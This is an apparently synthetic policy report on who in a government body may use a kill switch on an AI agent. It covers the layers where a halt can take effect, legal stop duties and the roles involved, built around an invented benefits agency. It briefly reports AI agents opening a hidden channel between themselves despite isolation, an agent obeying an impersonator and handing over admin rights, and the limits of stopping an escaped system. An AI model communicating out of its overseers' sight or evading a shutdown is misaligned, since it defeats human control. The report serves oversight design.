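# Who may use an AI kill switch in a government body: dividing the power between security officers, administrators, oversight bodies and model stewards

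## What can be stopped, and who has a claim to stop it

A kill switch is a prepared means of stopping a machine quickly. Such switches are common on factory floors (The Indian Express, 2026), and refineries and chemical plants have automatic ones that halt a process when sensors detect a hazard. The idea is harder to apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which cannot be shut off at a single point because it depends on software, networks and data centres that may belong to several companies and be located in several countries.

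Government bodies now use AI to decide claims, send letters and search records. In this setting, a kill switch is any prepared way to quickly halt an AI component or cut off its ability to act. An AI component is the part of a service that an AI model performs, together with the software that lets the model act. The switch is usually several measures controlled by several people.

Being able to stop a component matters most when it is an agent. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* defines an AI agent as a system that can perceive and act on its environment, often autonomously, to achieve specific goals. In its example of scheduling a meeting, a simple assistant suggests times and leaves a person to send the invitations, while a highly autonomous agent sends them itself and reports afterwards. An official can ignore a bad suggestion, but once an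 agent has sent the invitations, or cut off somebody's payments, a person has to stop it and then correct what it did.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency uses an AI agent that reads claims, checks them against official records and decides 1,200 of them an hour. The agent can also suspend a claimant's payments. An outside company provides the model and hosts it on its own machines, while the agency's technicians run the software that connects the model to the payment system. One morning the agent starts suspending payments to people who have done nothing wrong.

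### Four questions about any stop

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the phrase "kill switch" misleadingly presents a problem of institutional design as one of engineering. He breaks the problem into four questions. What can people stop, where, how fast, and at what risk of causing harm? Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection? What evidence justifies a stop? And whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one?

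The emergency button on an escalator is a simple case. It stops the steps, and anyone present may press it. The danger is visible and takes no training to recognise, yet people still fail to press the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened round his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

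At the benefits agency, none of the four answers is obvious. A wrongful suspension looks like a rightful one until somebody opens the file, so the evidence of a fault is a change in a rate, which takes time and some skill to interpret. Claimants who phone the agency may know that something is wrong before its staff do, and the agency has to decide beforehand whether their complaints count as grounds for a halt. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds similar gaps in American lawmakers' proposals, which leave unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

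### Kinds of stop

A graded stop is a set of halts of rising severity. For the benefits agent, the mildest would be a cap on the number of claims it may decide in an hour. The agency could go further and suspend one function, so that the agent still decides claims but can no longer change anyone's payments. More severely, technicians could revoke the agent's access to its tools by cancelling the passwords and digital keys that let it into the payment system and the records. It could then produce decisions but not carry them out. The supplier could stop the model, which would then produce nothing. The most severe stop would turn off the model, the software and the connections together, leaving staff to work by hand.

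Security agencies already recommend most of these steps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The agencies also want agents to keep some functions when others fail, and operators to be able to return an agent to an earlier working version. Returning to an earlier version is closer to a repair than a halt, but it may be the quickest remedy if a recent update introduced the fault.

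An illustrative case from the Government of Canada describes a mild stop. An agent in a government service drafts replies to the public and routes their cases. It is supposed only to draft, but during a surge in demand it starts triggering case closures, because certain actions in the ticketing system close a case automatically. When it attempts such a closure, the agent pauses itself and alerts the team. Employees also have a one-click stop button and a tested procedure for reopening the affected cases, so the whole service never has to go down.

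Narrow halts like this one do less damage than broad ones, but they depend on a correct diagnosis of the fault. If the benefits agent is only misapplying the rule on suspensions, taking away its power to suspend is enough. But if an attacker has its credentials, the same step leaves the attacker free to read every claimant's file. An official who cannot yet tell which has happened has some reason to start with the broader halt and narrow it later.

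### Six places where a halt can take effect

When a model writes that a certain claimant's payments should stop, the text does nothing by itself. A separate program reads it and sends an instruction to the payment system, using credentials the agency issued. Perez builds on this separation between the model and the program that runs it. Because the program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop it, whatever the model produces.

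He identifies at least six places where someone can halt a running agent. In the table, a "deployer" is the organisation that uses the agent, here the benefits agency.

| Where the halt takes effect | Who usually controls it | What the halt does | What it leaves running or undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Ends new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
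| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The server that runs the program | Deployer or cloud operator | Shuts the program down | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model stays available to other users |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with its earlier instructions to tools still in progress |
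| The processors beneath the model | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds computing hardware | Present export controls govern who acquires chips, and do not reach chips already in operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Cuts the electricity | Effects on other systems remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

If the supplier stops the model at the agency's request, suspensions that the program has already sent to the payment system still go through. If the agency instead revokes the agent's credentials for the payment system, new suspensions stop even though the model is still producing them, unless the program can block payments another way, such as through a fraud-control service that the agency overlooked. Shutting down the program's server may not be enough either, because an automatic recovery routine could restart the program on another machine.

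For most government bodies, the interfaces look like the best place to start, because the institution controls them itself and doesn't have to wait for another firm to respond. This works only if someone has listed every route by which the agent can act and has kept the list up to date.

The two lowest layers are of little practical use to a benefits agency. Researchers have proposed processors that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorisation, but Perez treats this as a proposal for future law. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its power, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. Cutting the grid connection also may not stop a system, since on-site backup power kept data centres running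 after they lost theirs in two recent events. An escaped system is a much more extreme case than a faulty benefits agent, but backup power would work the same way in both. Cutting all power to a data centre would also interrupt service to its other customers.

Perez's list is open-ended. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software components, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. He counts that channel as another place where a halt could have taken effect. A body that runs several agents together would do well to look for similar channels between them.

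Halting the agent at any of these places does not reverse what it has already done, and repairing those effects is a separate job. Even if the agency halts the agent at 10:00, letters have already gone out, records have changed, and a claimant whose payments stopped at 9:55 is still without money at noon.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the same ground into "intervention levels". These run from the hardware and physical infrastructure that an AI system needs up to the software and communications through which it acts. Feldgoise and colleagues caution that the levels correspond only roughly to the layers of the technology. They add that a halt at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can block one network address or disconnect a great many, and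 can disconnect one chip in a data centre or the entire building. An official choosing a stop must therefore decide both where to apply it and how much to cut off there.

Feldgoise and colleagues also use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a particular switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. They recommend that anyone ordering a stop first establish where the incident originates, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify afterwards that it worked. Contact details are easy to neglect, but an agency that relies on its cloud operator to shut down a server needs a phone number that somebody will answer at any hour.

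Wherever the halt takes effect, it must not depend on the AI system's cooperation, so the Government of Canada asks departments to keep a pause and disable mechanism outside the agent.

### The people with a claim to the switch

Official titles are a poor guide to who should have the power to stop an AI system. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, a department's chief data officer should take the lead on adopting and governing AI. The chief information officer manages information technology, information and data, and departments consult their privacy, security and legal teams about risks. This arrangement is sensible for running a project, but it doesn't specify who may stop a system once it is running. Roles are easier to reason about than titles. Different governments will assign them to different posts, and one person may sometimes hold more than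 one.

The security officer is responsible for the body's information security and incident response, and has a claim to stop a misbehaving agent because it may be under attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances. An intruder compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, then alters contracts and approves payments. The intruder acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and the attack is detected late. A colleague without security training might mistake such an attack for normal operation or a software fault.

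The administrator is a senior official who runs the institution or service and is responsible for keeping it going. When an agent stops, unprocessed claims pile up, and the administrator has to explain the delay to ministers and the public. The administrator therefore has good reason to be heard, but also a motive to leave a doubtful system running.

The model steward is the person or team inside the institution that monitors and maintains the model in use. At the benefits agency, the steward knows that about one decision in a hundred is normally a wrongful suspension, and is therefore best placed to recognise that a rate of one in ten indicates a fault rather than chance variation.

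An oversight body, typically a data protection authority, supervises the institution's conduct from outside its chain of command. It has less direct knowledge of the facts than anyone inside, but it has a claim to intervene because it has no backlog to worry about or project to defend. Its decision is an override when it binds the institution against its administrators' wishes.

Two other parties may be in a position to use the switch, whether or not anyone has given them authority. The duty operator is the staff member supervising the AI component at a given moment, who may well be junior, alone, and the first to see something odd. The supplier is the outside company that provides or hosts the model and may be able to cut off access to it.

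"The supplier" can be several firms. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) studies the European Union's AI Act, which divides obligations among the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer of that system. The paper argues that agents widen the existing gaps in what these parties know about one another's work. It also discusses the resulting "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is spread over too many parties for disclosure duties alone to be enough. The benefits agency might have a contract with the company that built its agent, while that company rents the model from a second company and the model runs on a third company's machines. The agency's contract may give it a phone number for only the first company.

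### The right to stop, the ability to stop, and two things people confuse with them

Stop authority is the recognised right to order a halt. Often one person holds this right and another has the technical ability to carry out the halt. The agency's chief executive may have the right to stop the agent but not know how, while a technician with the right password could stop it in seconds but might face discipline for doing so. Perez sees this mismatch as the central difficulty with agents, and it recurs in his study of some 1,400 AI incidents. In his account, the party with legal authority may lack the means to stop an agent, and the party best placed to see the danger may have neither the authority nor the means.

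The opposite failure occurs when a system obeys someone who has no right to command it. In a documented case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs authentication (a check on who is giving it) and a check that this person is entitled to order that particular halt. For example, the duty operator might have the right to pause the agent but not to cancel the agency's contract with its supplier.

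A duty to notify is an obligation to tell someone about a stop, and it does not give that person a veto. Organisations easily confuse notification with permission. A rule that the operator must "inform the security officer before stopping the agent" becomes a requirement for permission the first time the officer says to wait or does not pick up. Whoever drafts the procedure should specify whether the operator may act before getting an answer.

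Restart authority, finally, is the right to decide that a stopped component may run again. The right to stop a component does not include it. A duty operator may be right to halt the agent on suspicion, because waiting for proof would let the harm continue, but showing that the fault has gone takes other evidence and probably other people. Perez found that none of the forty legal instruments he surveyed specifies who may authorise a return to service.

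These distinctions also apply to accountability. The Government of Canada wants every agent to have a clearly named role accountable for its results, with a delegate for absences, and wants departments to be able to pause an agent when its ownership is unclear. But a department could name that role without settling whether the duty operator may act while the person in that role is asleep.

### What the fault costs the invented agency

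The invented agency's agent normally suspends payments wrongly in 1% of its decisions, or 12 of the 1,200 it makes each hour. The fault raises the rate to 25%, or 300 an hour. Each wrongful suspension costs 150 euros to correct, so the 288 additional mistakes cost 43,200 euros for every hour the agent keeps running. This figure excludes the harm to people who miss a rent payment as a result.

Stopping the agent also costs money. During a stop, a fallback, meaning a manual or simpler process, keeps the service going. Here the fallback is the agency's own staff, who can handle 300 of the 1,200 claims that arrive each hour. The other 900 wait, and each delayed claim costs 5 euros per hour of stoppage, so the first hour costs 4,500 euros. If new claims keep arriving at the usual pace, 1,800 are waiting in the second hour, at a cost of 9,000 euros, which brings the total for a two-hour stop to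 13,500 euros.

A missed stop is a failure to halt a component that was causing harm, and a false stop is a halt when nothing was seriously wrong. With these figures, the first hour of a missed stop costs nearly ten times as much as the first hour of a false one, which is a strong reason to let people stop the agent on incomplete evidence. But the advantage of stopping shrinks as the hours pass. By the tenth hour, 9,000 claims are waiting and the stoppage costs 45,000 euros an hour, slightly more than the fault did. An agency that could stop the agent quickly but had no workable plan for restarting it would replace the cost of the fault with the cost of a long stoppage.

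The agency could instead choose a narrower halt, withdrawing only the agent's power to suspend payments and sending every suspension it proposes to the staff. The mistaken proposals alone would number 300 an hour, which is all the staff can handle, and the justified ones would add to that. A queue would still form, but the people in it would keep receiving their money while they waited.

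## Finding out what the law already decides

At the invented benefits agency, every hour of the fault costs 43,200 euros, so the agency has good reason to decide in advance who may stop its agent. But it can't decide everything itself, because some rules require an institution to stop a system in certain circumstances, and others give a particular officer a say in whether the system may keep running. The agency should list these rules before it writes its own.

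The search has to cover more than the national AI law. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) treats each government's AI policy as a portfolio of statutes, executive instructions, standards and guidance. It records legal force separately, because a voluntary framework can cover the same conduct as a statute in more detail but carry no penalty. It also ties each judgement to a specific provision and gives the date its search ended.

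An institution can use this method to make its own list. Each entry should give the provision, whether it binds the institution, and when it starts to apply. It should also state who must act, what must stop, what triggers the duty, and who may allow the system to run again, though this last field will usually be blank.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that qualify, including public authorities' use of AI to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. The hypothetical agent in this report routinely does this work. The duties fall mainly on the deployer, here the agency, and on the provider, which supplies the system under its own name.

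The built-in stop comes from Article 14(4)(e), which requires the provider to design the system so that the people the deployer assigns to oversee it can interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and so that it halts in a safe state. The provider must also describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, so an auditor would start there. The instructions may not describe the stop, however, because Perez points out that the only technical measure these documentation rules name is one that helps people interpret the system's output.

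The Act doesn't define a safe state either, so the agency will have to choose a definition. For the benefits agent, it could mean that payments have stopped changing, or that staff have also reversed every suspension from the past hour.

Article 26(5) can oblige the agency itself to stop using a system. A deployer must monitor a high-risk system against the provider's instructions. If it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces these rules. This obligation falls on the deployer as a whole. Suppose the duty operator notices at 9:20 that a quarter of the agent's decisions are wrongful suspensions, but the chief executive doesn't hear about it until 11:00. The agency arguably had reason to consider that there was a risk from 9:20. If so, it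 was in breach for an hour and forty minutes while its staff looked for someone senior. Letting the operator suspend the agent would avoid this delay.

Perez calls this kind of trigger self-judging because the party that would have to stop and deal with the backlog also decides whether the threshold has been reached. The risks in question are to health, safety and fundamental rights, and lawyers could disagree about how many late payments amount to such a risk.

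Article 20 also requires the provider to take corrective action when it has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act. This may mean disabling, withdrawing or recalling the system, and the provider must inform the deployers. A system that meets every requirement might still cause harm, for example because the agency changed the format of its records.

Perez counts four actors with some power to halt a high-risk system: the overseer, the deployer, the provider and the regulator. He describes the first three as private, but in a government body the overseer and the deployer are public. His main criticism still applies there. The Act sets the order in which these parties inform one another but not the order in which they act, and it doesn't require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped running.

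Under Article 25, the agency becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the agency had bought a general office assistant and used it to decide claims, it would owe the provider's duties, including the built-in stop. The company that sold the assistant would no longer count as the provider of that system, though it might still be running the model on its own machines. Perez observes that the duty to act can move to the party less able to stop the system.

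*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the new provider a little more help. The original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, for example for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

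The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with any outside firm whose model, tools or services it builds in. Some free and open-source components are exempt. The agreement must cover the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaches of these duties can now lead to fines. Neither provision mentions stopping the system, but a provider cannot comply without a working way to stop it, so the agency could fairly argue that the agreement must cover one.

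None of the four articles applies yet. The amendments postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late. They will apply to Annex III uses such as benefits decisions from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. They will apply to AI in products covered by EU product-safety legislation from 2 August 2028.

Under a transitional rule, a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years before the law requires it to have a stop button, while one launched a few weeks later would need the button on its first day. An agency whose supplier regularly replaces the underlying model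 should take legal advice on whether a replacement counts as a significant change.

The postponement does not affect duties that already apply, including those on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The company that provides the agency's model may therefore have obligations now, even though the agency's own duty to suspend does not apply for another year.

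The amended Act also calls for European Commission guidelines on Articles 14, 25 and 26, with particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. These might clarify whose knowledge counts as the deployer's. For now, the institution has to decide who orders the halt and on what evidence, and who allows a restart.

### American federal agencies

Congress has enacted no general law on stopping AI systems. The main rule for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum binds executive departments and agencies, including independent regulators, but does not cover national security systems and creates no rights for the public.

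M-25-21 appears to still be in force. A White House list of OMB memoranda that runs to late June 2026 shows no successor. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, was applying it to hiring, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*.

Anyone looking for a later replacement should search for both "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" (or "SI"). Older documents use the first term, but a presidential order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to use the second instead in most official communications, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

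The strict rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights, safety or access to important government services. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it decides requests for critical benefits, determines whether people remain eligible, or detects fraud. A use can still be high-impact if a person oversees the decision.

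By April 2026 agencies had to document seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- training for operators
- human oversight
- a route of appeal
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The memorandum covers only the functions that rely on AI, so an American benefits agency could switch off its agent and keep the rest of its claims system running.

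This duty applies when an agency fails to follow the practices, but an agency can follow all seven and still have a system that does harm. The invented agency might have tested its agent, assessed its impact and trained its staff, and still encountered the fault. The memorandum's opening pages go further, requiring a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level" and requiring agencies to stop using it if proper mitigation is impossible. But they do not specify how to measure an appropriate level or which official would carry out the plan. The memorandum also calls for a fail-safe against significant harm, though only when practicable and consistent with existing agency practice.

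Each agency must have a chief AI officer, who may be an existing official such as the chief information officer. This officer oversees compliance and tracks high-impact uses. M-25-21 gives the officer no express power to order a halt, but the officer can cause one indirectly. The officer may at any time revoke a waiver, or reverse a colleague's finding that a use is not high-impact, which makes the minimum practices apply to that use. Either decision can put a running system out of compliance, and the agency must then discontinue it until it complies. This could work against a system with a long-standing defect, but it would be far too slow for an agent that is wrongly suspending 300 people an hour.

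A waiver exempts a particular application from one or more of the requirements. The chief AI officer may grant one after finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer may not delegate this responsibility to subordinates, must recertify each waiver annually, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* identifies this last requirement as an addition to the previous administration's rules.

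Auditors should look hardest at waivers based on critical operations. The invented agency's staff can handle only a quarter of incoming claims by hand, so its managers could argue that almost any safeguard that slows the agent impedes critical work. The officer who weighs that argument is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

The duty to discontinue may not apply for other reasons. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. An agency may also conclude that its AI is not a principal basis for the decision. OPM does this in its hiring guidance. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM thinks AI support for evaluating applicants is probably not high-impact.

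According to MeriTalk, the exemption applies only if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. If officials merely ratify what the AI produces, the use is high-impact. OPM's guidance covers only hiring, but its test is useful for benefits too. The invented agency would fail it even if staff approved every decision, since people who can process 300 claims an hour cannot independently review 1,200.

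Older security rules also apply. OMB's Circular A-130 requires an authorisation to operate, the formal decision by which an official accepts the security risk of running an information system. Vought's memorandum keeps that requirement in force for AI systems. He treats accepting the risk of a particular AI use as a separate decision, and wants agencies to assign it to accountable officials at the lowest appropriate level. The memorandum also leaves officials' existing legal powers intact.

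A running AI component may therefore depend on two signatures, one for the AI use and one for the information system that contains it. An auditor should identify both signatories and ask on what grounds, and how quickly, each may withdraw approval. Stopping an agent by withdrawing authorisation for the whole system could disrupt other work. If staff use the same system to process claims by hand, the agency would lose that fallback too.

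### Countries without an AI statute

The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. Canada came closest, but its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in 2025 with the bill that contained it. The United Kingdom relies on existing sector regulators. Singapore uses non-binding tools, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that it issued a framework for agentic AI in January 2026.

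Of the four governments, Canada's guidance comes nearest to naming who may halt a system. Under its guide on agentic AI, discussed earlier, a named role should be accountable for each agent, and employees in the guide's illustrative case have a stop button. A Canadian department could reasonably infer that ordinary staff may use it, but an illustration in a guide is weak protection for an employee whose manager disagrees. The department would do better to write the permission into its own rules. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice is also only guidance, and deals more with how to limit an agent than with who may limit one.

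Voluntary standards can help with the drafting. The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, calls for working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 suggests a plan for returning to an earlier version and support for turning features off. Neither has legal force by itself, but Prabhakar and colleagues point out that governments can make such expectations a condition of selling to them. An institution should therefore check its procurement rules and existing contracts as well as its statutes.

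### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Few jurisdictions have gone further than these. Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including national laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that prohibit a particular output. He does not claim to have covered every jurisdiction.

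He checked whether each instrument gives a public authority the power to order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires the system to have a built-in capacity to halt. He then recorded whether the halt would affect a system in operation, a service or its use, a system's presence on the market, or the development or deployment of a model. He did not count measures that suspend a single user and leave the system running for everyone else.

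Only seven of the forty contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Of these, only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization are aimed at a system in operation. The others can have little to do with stopping a faulty agent. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running wherever else the provider has licensed it.

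In Korea, the head of any central administrative agency may require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient, which may be another agency, must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no body is dedicated to it. The power would rarely help the invented agency's claimants either, since a missed rent payment is serious but seldom an imminent threat to life.

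Vietnam's law has a wider trigger, a serious incident, after which developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Perez thinks that, of the national instruments he studied, this one assigns responsibility for stopping a system most completely, but a government body must still decide which of its own officials may stop its use of a system.

Thirteen of the forty instruments in the seven-in-forty figure are American state laws on companion chatbots, which have little to do with government services. Counting them as one instrument would make the figure seven in 28. Perez also includes laws that have been enacted but do not yet apply. The EU's stop duties do not apply until December 2027, so of the three provisions aimed at running systems, only the Korean and Vietnamese ones already apply.

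More important for a public body, the forty in the survey do not include M-25-21, which requires American agencies to discontinue non-compliant AI. An American official who relied on the survey alone would miss the rule most directly addressed to their agency. Officials elsewhere should likewise check the directives and security policies that bind their own administration.

The table sets out the main entries for a benefits agency, in the order in which this section has discussed them.

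| Rule | Role named | Trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Provider builds the stop; assigned overseer uses it | Overseer's judgement | No definition of a safe state; applies to benefits systems from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to consider that the system presents a risk | No official named inside the institution; no duty to confirm the halt |
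| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | Reason to consider that the system does not conform | A conforming system can still do harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | New provider | New name, substantial modification or change of purpose | The duty may pass to a body that cannot stop the model |
| US memorandum M-25-21, discontinuation | Agency | High-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices | No official named to order the halt |
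| US memorandum M-25-21, waivers | Chief AI officer | Requirement would raise overall risk or impede critical operations | The same officer promotes AI adoption |
| US Circular A-130 | Official who authorises the information system | Depends on the agency's authorisation rules | Withdrawal may also take down the fallback |
| Canadian guide on agentic AI | Accountable role, with a delegate | Unclear ownership, among others | Guidance only; silent on whether staff may act before reaching that person |
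| Korean Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central administrative agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No lead agency; most wrongful benefit decisions fall outside it |

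## Assigning the power to stop among the four roles

Most of the laws in the previous section require an institution to stop a system but do not specify which official gives the order. The institution has to divide the power among its security officer, its administrator, its model steward and the oversight body, and decide how much the duty operator may do alone. There are few direct comparisons of these roles, but there is better evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and on what was missing when nobody did.

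### Who stopped the systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez drew on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed beforehand. He resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had registered before applying it. He removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

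In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez did not count measures taken after the harm was over. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop.

The other 241 incidents did include a stop. Private institutions, such as the systems' developers, decided on 76 of the stops, government authorities ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off the system in another 34. A technical mechanism inside the system stopped it in only 32, which is probably what most people think "kill switch" means.

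One of the court cases concerned Australia's automated "robodebt" scheme, which had sent people false notices of benefit debts. Perez counts the case as a judicial stop, but when a court set one of the debts aside in 2019, officials inside the government had already stopped raising debts by that method.

Perez asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where it was not stopped. In 340 of them, a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. One of the 506 is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but no one halted it, including the courts that heard challenges.

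These totals suggest that an institution should settle authority before technology, but the pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems. Authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm but only 20% of those involving physical harm. It was missing in 87% of the cases with non-agentic systems but only 14% (5 of 35) of those with agentic ones.

The invented benefits agent falls on both sides of this divide because it is agentic and causes economic harm. The agentic figure is probably the weaker guide, since 23 of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. A car that cannot recognise a hazard needs technology that may not exist yet, whereas the agency can halt its agent by revoking credentials it already controls. Six cases are too few to be sure, though, so the agency should check that its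 methods for stopping the agent work, as well as who may use them.

### How far the study can be trusted

The database contains only reported incidents. If an agency noticed a fault and paused its agent within ten minutes, the episode would probably never reach the database. The true share of faulty systems that somebody stops may therefore be well above 20%.

The two models also disagreed fairly often. Before Perez resolved their differences, they agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. He recorded the split between missing authority and missing technology only after resolving the disagreements, so there is no agreement figure for it. When he re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, he changed the answer in five. The main result looks more reliable than these figures suggest,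 because about 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout had no stop.

The count of 506 cases of missing authority depends heavily on deepfakes. Perez's rules treat harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a gap in the law, because the law mainly lacks a duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in explaining 331 of the 506 cases. Without them, missing authority would still outnumber missing technology, but only by 175 cases to 126. Perez also ran a narrower test on the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models. Reclassifying those cases lowers the share that lacked authority from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on the category they move to.

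Most public bodies that run their own agents could switch them off but have no duty to do so, which also makes the results harder to apply to them. In such a case, one coder might say that a stop was available and nobody used it, and another that nobody had the authority to require one. The two models' classifications differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents.

The study therefore gives good reason to settle authority in advance, but it does not compare officials within one institution. The 340 unused stops also show that having the means to stop a system is not enough. Perez gives the example of pilots, who are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable but do so in only about 3% of such approaches. An institution should therefore consider who is likely to use the power as well as who deserves it.

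### How the roles compare at the invented agency

The entries below are assumptions about the invented agency. A real institution should replace the times with ones it has measured in a drill.

| Role | First sign of trouble | What this person or body can do directly | Time from first sign to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer | Unusual use of accounts, tools or data | Revoke credentials, close accounts, cut connections | 10 to 30 minutes |
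| Administrator | A briefing from staff, or a call from a minister's office | Give orders to technicians | One to three hours |
| Oversight body | Complaints from claimants, or a report from the agency | Issue an order to the agency | Days to months |
| Model steward | A change in the rate or pattern of decisions | Lower limits, switch off a function, restore an earlier version | 10 to 30 minutes, in office hours |
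| Duty operator | Odd decisions on the screen, or complaints that colleagues pass on | Use the pause controls the agency has prepared | Under five minutes |

### The security officer

Many institutions would give the switch to the security officer by default. The officer already runs incident response, often with somebody on call at night, and controls the credentials through which the agent acts. Somebody else is responsible for the backlog that builds up when the agent stops, so the officer has little reason to hesitate. Speed matters most during an attack, when an intruder can use every minute of delay to read files or redirect payments.

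But many faults are not attacks. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends passing an agent's requests through a gateway that watches for abnormal behaviour, such as sudden spikes in requests, large or unusual data transfers, and repeated refusals of permission. The invented agency's fault would produce none of these signs. The agent uses its own credentials to open the right files at its usual speed, then makes the wrong decision. A security officer with sole power to stop it might see nothing wrong until a colleague called.

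Security officers are also likely to cut off too much. They answer for a breach but not for unpaid claims, so a broad halt looks safe to them. At the invented agency, the officer might disable an account that the agent shares with the staff who process claims by hand, which would stop the fallback as well as the agent. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, another security company, advises giving each agent workload its own identity, which IT staff can revoke if necessary. The officer could then remove the agent's access without affecting anyone else's.

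### The administrator

The administrator is the only person inside the institution who answers for both missed stops and false stops. The administrator is also the only one in the table who can move staff to the fallback and spend money on it.

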